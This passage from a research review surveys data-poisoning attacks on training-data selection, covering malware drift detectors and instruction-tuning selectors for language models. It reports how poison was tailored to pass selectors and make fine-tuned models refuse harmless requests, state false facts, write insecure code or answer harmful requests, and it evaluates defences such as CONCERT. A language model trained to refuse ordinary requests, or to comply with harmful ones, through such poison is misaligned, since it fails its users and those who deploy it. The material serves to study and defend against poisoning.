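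When Yang and colleagues included the drift detector in their measure of success, more poison could make the whole attack less successful. One of their detectors, CADE, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the centre of each known class. It must also reconstruct the file from those numbers. As the number of harmless files with the trigger grows, a small detector cannot fit them all near the centre of the harmless class, so it moves them outwards. Malware with the trigger moves outwards too, and so looks more drifted.

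On Windows, for example, one CADE model represented each file with only eight numbers. When the trigger came from a similar small detector, increasing the poison from 100 samples to 1,000 raised the average anomaly score of triggered malware from 504 to 1,016, and the attack's success against the classifier alone from 87% to 91%. With 128 numbers per file, the anomaly score fell slightly, from 15.2 to 14.6. On the Android data, though, the score rose even with the larger detector, from 57 to 92, as the poison increased from 500 samples to 4,000.

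A trigger meant to make files look typical can make this crowding worse. In the poisoning of the small CADE model on the Android data, triggers designed on a substitute drift detector pushed even more files towards the crowded centre, so they did much worse than triggers designed on a substitute classifier.

The two parts of the attack can also help each other. The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures a file's distance from a boundary between the classes instead of from their centres. A file pushed far onto the harmless side of that boundary can then count as typical, even if it looks like no harmless program in the training data. In tests without poisoning, large triggers designed to fool the classifier got past Transcendent better than triggers designed using a drift detector, while the opposite was true of CADE. The attack worked much better still when Transcendent took its measurements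 from the classifier's own last layer. A drift detector therefore seems to protect more when it doesn't share the classifier's representation of the data, which also supports scoring the pool with a separate model.

These experiments don't show whether the poison would be selected. Yang and colleagues assume that every sample added in retraining is poison, and they choose the most drifted samples from the attacker's own set, with no clean files in the pool. The study therefore gives no selection rate or enrichment factor. The attacker knows only about 4,095 harmless Android apps, so adding 4,000 means using nearly all of them. At 500 inspections a month, those samples would also fill the entire budget for eight months. A real attacker would probably get far less poison into the training data.

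### Choosing fine-tuning data for a language model

Developers of language models also choose training data from large pools. In instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, each record consists of a request and a response. A program called a selector scores the records, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those with the highest scores. This is not active learning, because the responses are already written and no annotator is involved. The scarce resource is the training budget rather than an expert's time. Even so, a poison record must both score above the cut-off and change the model once it is in the training set.

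Ren and colleagues call an attack on this process "utility-hijacking", because the attacker makes harmful records look useful. They tested three kinds of poison, meant to make a model refuse harmless requests, believe false facts or write insecure code. The selectors judge usefulness in different ways:

- Influence-based selectors, such as LESS, estimate how training on a record would affect the model's performance on examples the developer cares about.
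- Difficulty-based selectors, such as IFD, favour records whose responses the model finds hard to predict even when it has seen the request.
- Quality-based selectors, such as DEITA and AlpaGasus, rely on ratings of the records by a language model.

In the main tests, poison was 6% to 10% of the pool and the selector kept the top 15%. The enrichment factor (the concentration of poison after selection divided by the concentration before) therefore couldn't exceed 6.67. The selection rates in the table follow from the enrichment factors.

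| Poison | Selector | Selection rate | Enrichment factor | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | IFD | 91% | 6.07 | Refusals rise from 0% to 94% |
| Refusal | DEITA | 14% | 0.93 | Refusals rise from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 55% | 3.64 | Score on a truthfulness test falls 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 3% | 0.20 | Score falls 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 100% | 6.67 | Insecure answers rise from 0% to 57% |
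| Insecure code | IFD | 0% | 0 | Not tested |

No type of selector was safe in general. DEITA and AlpaGasus both rate quality, but DEITA concentrated the false facts and AlpaGasus removed nearly all of them. LESS concentrated the refusal poison about fivefold but let through hardly any false facts (enrichment factor 0.09). IFD presumably favours unjustified refusals because a refusal is a surprising answer to a harmless question.

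Adapting the poison to the selector made a large difference, since IFD concentrated the unadapted refusal poison by a factor of only 1.21. The adapted poison was still harmful, but a high enrichment factor didn't guarantee a large effect. With LESS, the refusal rate reached only 19%, compared with 94% for IFD. General ability hardly changed in either the false-fact or the insecure-code tests, so a developer who checked only standard benchmark scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

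### Does selection make the same poison worse?

Ren and colleagues also compare training on a whole pool with training on a selection that includes some of the same poison, a comparison missing from Müller and Böttinger's experiments. Their pool held 5,500 records, of which 500 contained false facts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool lost 3.4 points on the truthfulness test, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The model lost 6.2 points when trained on the 825 records that IFD selected, only 200 of which were poison. The selection contained less poison than the pool, but also far less clean data to offset it.

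A further control replaced IFD's 200 poison records with 200 drawn at random from the same 500 and kept the same clean records. In a single run, the damage to the main truthfulness score was identical. So IFD doesn't seem to have picked especially harmful records, and the damage probably came from the poison records' larger share of the training data. The refusal results also support this explanation. When the developer replaced LESS with random selection, the enrichment factor fell to 1.11 and the refusal rate dropped from 19% to 1%.

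When IFD kept the top 5% of records, enrichment of the false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the scoring model grew from 8 billion parameters to 32 billion. Enrichment was also higher when poison was rarer, at 10.78 with 1% poison in the pool and 12.81 with 0.5%. But poison made up only 11% and 6% of the selected records in those two cases, compared with roughly two-thirds when it was about 10% of the pool, so higher enrichment doesn't mean more harm. Ren and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model in the tests of scale or low poison rates, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

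### A defence that combines two selectors

Ren and colleagues propose a two-part defence called CONCERT. First, an audit checks whether the selector takes more records from any one supplier than chance would explain. Second, the developer adds another selector, the one whose rankings agree least with the first selector's, and judges each record by the worse of its two ranks. A record that ranks highly with only one selector is therefore unlikely to be selected. The number of selected records stays the same.

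CONCERT reduced the enrichment factor for false facts from 3.59 to 0.67 and the harm by 75%, though in a single set of runs. It let through no insecure-code poison, and the fine-tuned model gave no insecure answers to 90 test requests in any of three runs. CONCERT kept 90% to 96% of the valuable clean records that the original selector would have chosen, whereas switching to the other selector would have kept only 51% to 60%.

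They also tested an attacker who knew the rule and used it to choose among ready-made poison records. The insecure code still didn't get through, and enrichment of the false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. They didn't test an attacker who writes new records to satisfy both selectors.

The choice of the second selector is less reassuring, because in both cases that selector already resisted the poison by itself. For insecure code, IFD was the only candidate. For false facts, the rule selected AlpaGasus from three candidates, but another of them, IFD, had concentrated that poison as strongly as DEITA. Low agreement between two selectors doesn't prove that the second will reject the poison, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary pairs aren't automatically safe.

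The audit works well against a single supplier, but an attacker can easily weaken it by spreading the poison over several. With six suppliers, the more sensitive version of the test detected the poison 48% of the time for false facts and 34% for insecure code. The audit can also flag an honest supplier whose data is unusually good. A developer using active learning could run the same audit on a pool with reliable records of who supplied each sample, though nobody appears to have tried it.

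### Poison that passes a quality filter

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, studied an attacker who wants to make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. They mixed 100 poison records with 1,900 ordinary ones and used DataMan, a quality-rating program, to remove between 10% and 90% of the mixture.

The filter worked well against overtly harmful text. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of records eliminated 70% of this poison, and removing 90% eliminated all of it. Some other selectors did worse. In one test, a selector removed harmless records faster than harmful ones, so the proportion of harmful text in the remaining data rose even though the total amount of harmful text fell.

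Harmless-looking records were harder to remove. Some ordinary question-and-answer pairs weaken a model's safety training even though nothing in them is harmful. Sets of such pairs, chosen without regard to their quality scores, mostly survived moderate filtering. When the filter kept only 10% of the data, it kept 12% to 39% of these pairs, so they made up a larger share of the data than before filtering.

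Li and colleagues then made poison intended to keep its effect and score well. When they started from harmful records, the filter kept all of the poison after removing 50% of the records, and 91% or 92% of it after removing 90%. If the filter left 200 of the original 2,000 records, nearly half of those were poison, an enrichment factor of about 9 out of a possible 10. LlamaGuard, a program that checks text for harmful content, flagged 7 of these 100 poison records, compared with 87 of the 100 overtly harmful ones.

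The table compares small open models from 2023 and 2024 trained on clean and poisoned data. A language model scored their answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Model | No filtering: clean, poisoned | 90% removed: clean, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 2.25, 2.55 | 1.65, 3.30 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2.74, 3.94 | 1.73, 4.01 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 2.20, 3.42 | 1.69, 3.43 |

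For all three models, filtering made the clean version safer and widened the gap between it and the poisoned version. The gap grew from 0.30 to 1.65 for Llama2, but much less for Qwen2. The poisoned Llama3 and Qwen2 models were about as harmful with filtering as without it, and the poisoned Llama2 model was considerably more harmful with it.

Surviving selection again wasn't enough for poison made from harmless records. Between 83% and 85% of it survived 90% filtering, but Llama2 scored only 2.20 and Llama3 only 2.36 after training on it. Qwen2 scored 1.63, slightly lower than after training on clean data.

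### Transfer between models

Poison made for one language model usually worked on others. Li and colleagues took the harmful-seeded poison made for Llama2-7B-Chat and tested it on other models after removing 90% of the data. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 4.05, about the same as with its own poison. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 2.85, compared with 3.43 with its own poison. Larger versions of Llama2 scored 3.92 and 2.93, up from about 1.1 before any fine-tuning.

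By contrast, Zhi and colleagues' poison was selected no more often than by chance when the model had a different random starting point. But "transfer" means different things in the studies.

| Study | Difference from what the attacker prepared for | Selection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | A different model, which also selects the data | Did not transfer | Fell to about the random level |
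| Müller and Böttinger | Unknown head on a known feature extractor | 83% to 100% of poison selected | Accuracy fell by varying amounts |
| Yang and colleagues | Models trained on ten times as much data | Assumed, not measured | Usually fooled the classifier, less reliably both models |
| Ren and colleagues | A larger model of the same family | Enrichment factor of 7.07 | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | A different target model with the same selector | Unchanged by design | Transferred, to varying degrees |

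When Li and colleagues tested different target models, DataMan chose the data each time. Changing the target model couldn't change which records survived, so these tests only show that the harmful effect transfers between models. In an uncertainty-based active learner, the model being trained also selects the data, so an attacker working from the wrong model can fail both to get samples selected and to make them harmful.

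Some evidence suggests that selection transfers too. Li and colleagues found that poison made for DataMan also survived two other quality-based selectors better than the comparison poison did. Ren and colleagues found that poison prepared with an 8-billion-parameter model still became highly concentrated when the victim was a 32-billion-parameter model.

One likely reason is that quality ratings reflect properties of the text, such as completeness and fluency, which different selectors tend to agree on. Uncertainty scores depend much more on the individual model. The collision attack depends partly on the model, since it works with any head but only if the attacker knows the extractor. Selectors do not always agree on quality, however, as the opposite results for DEITA and AlpaGasus on false facts show.

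### Constraints that disappear without an annotator

An attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set writes both the request and the response, which correspond to the sample and its label. The developer therefore loses the protection of honest labels, and a record that states a falsehood as true can directly teach the model something wrong.

The poison also doesn't have to look right to a person when it is selected. The developer can still check the records with moderation software or have people read a sample, but these checks are separate from scoring. A fluent false statement may pass where an annotator who knew the subject would have corrected it.

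An attacker who only wants to waste the developer's money also gains little, unless the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning. Poison can displace useful records, but it doesn't use up an expert's time, and the size of the training set is fixed in advance.

The timing problem is easier because the studies select data once, before fine-tuning, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how the scores will change after several rounds of labelling and retraining. The lack of an annotator is not the reason, and the problem would return if a developer selected data repeatedly with an updated model.
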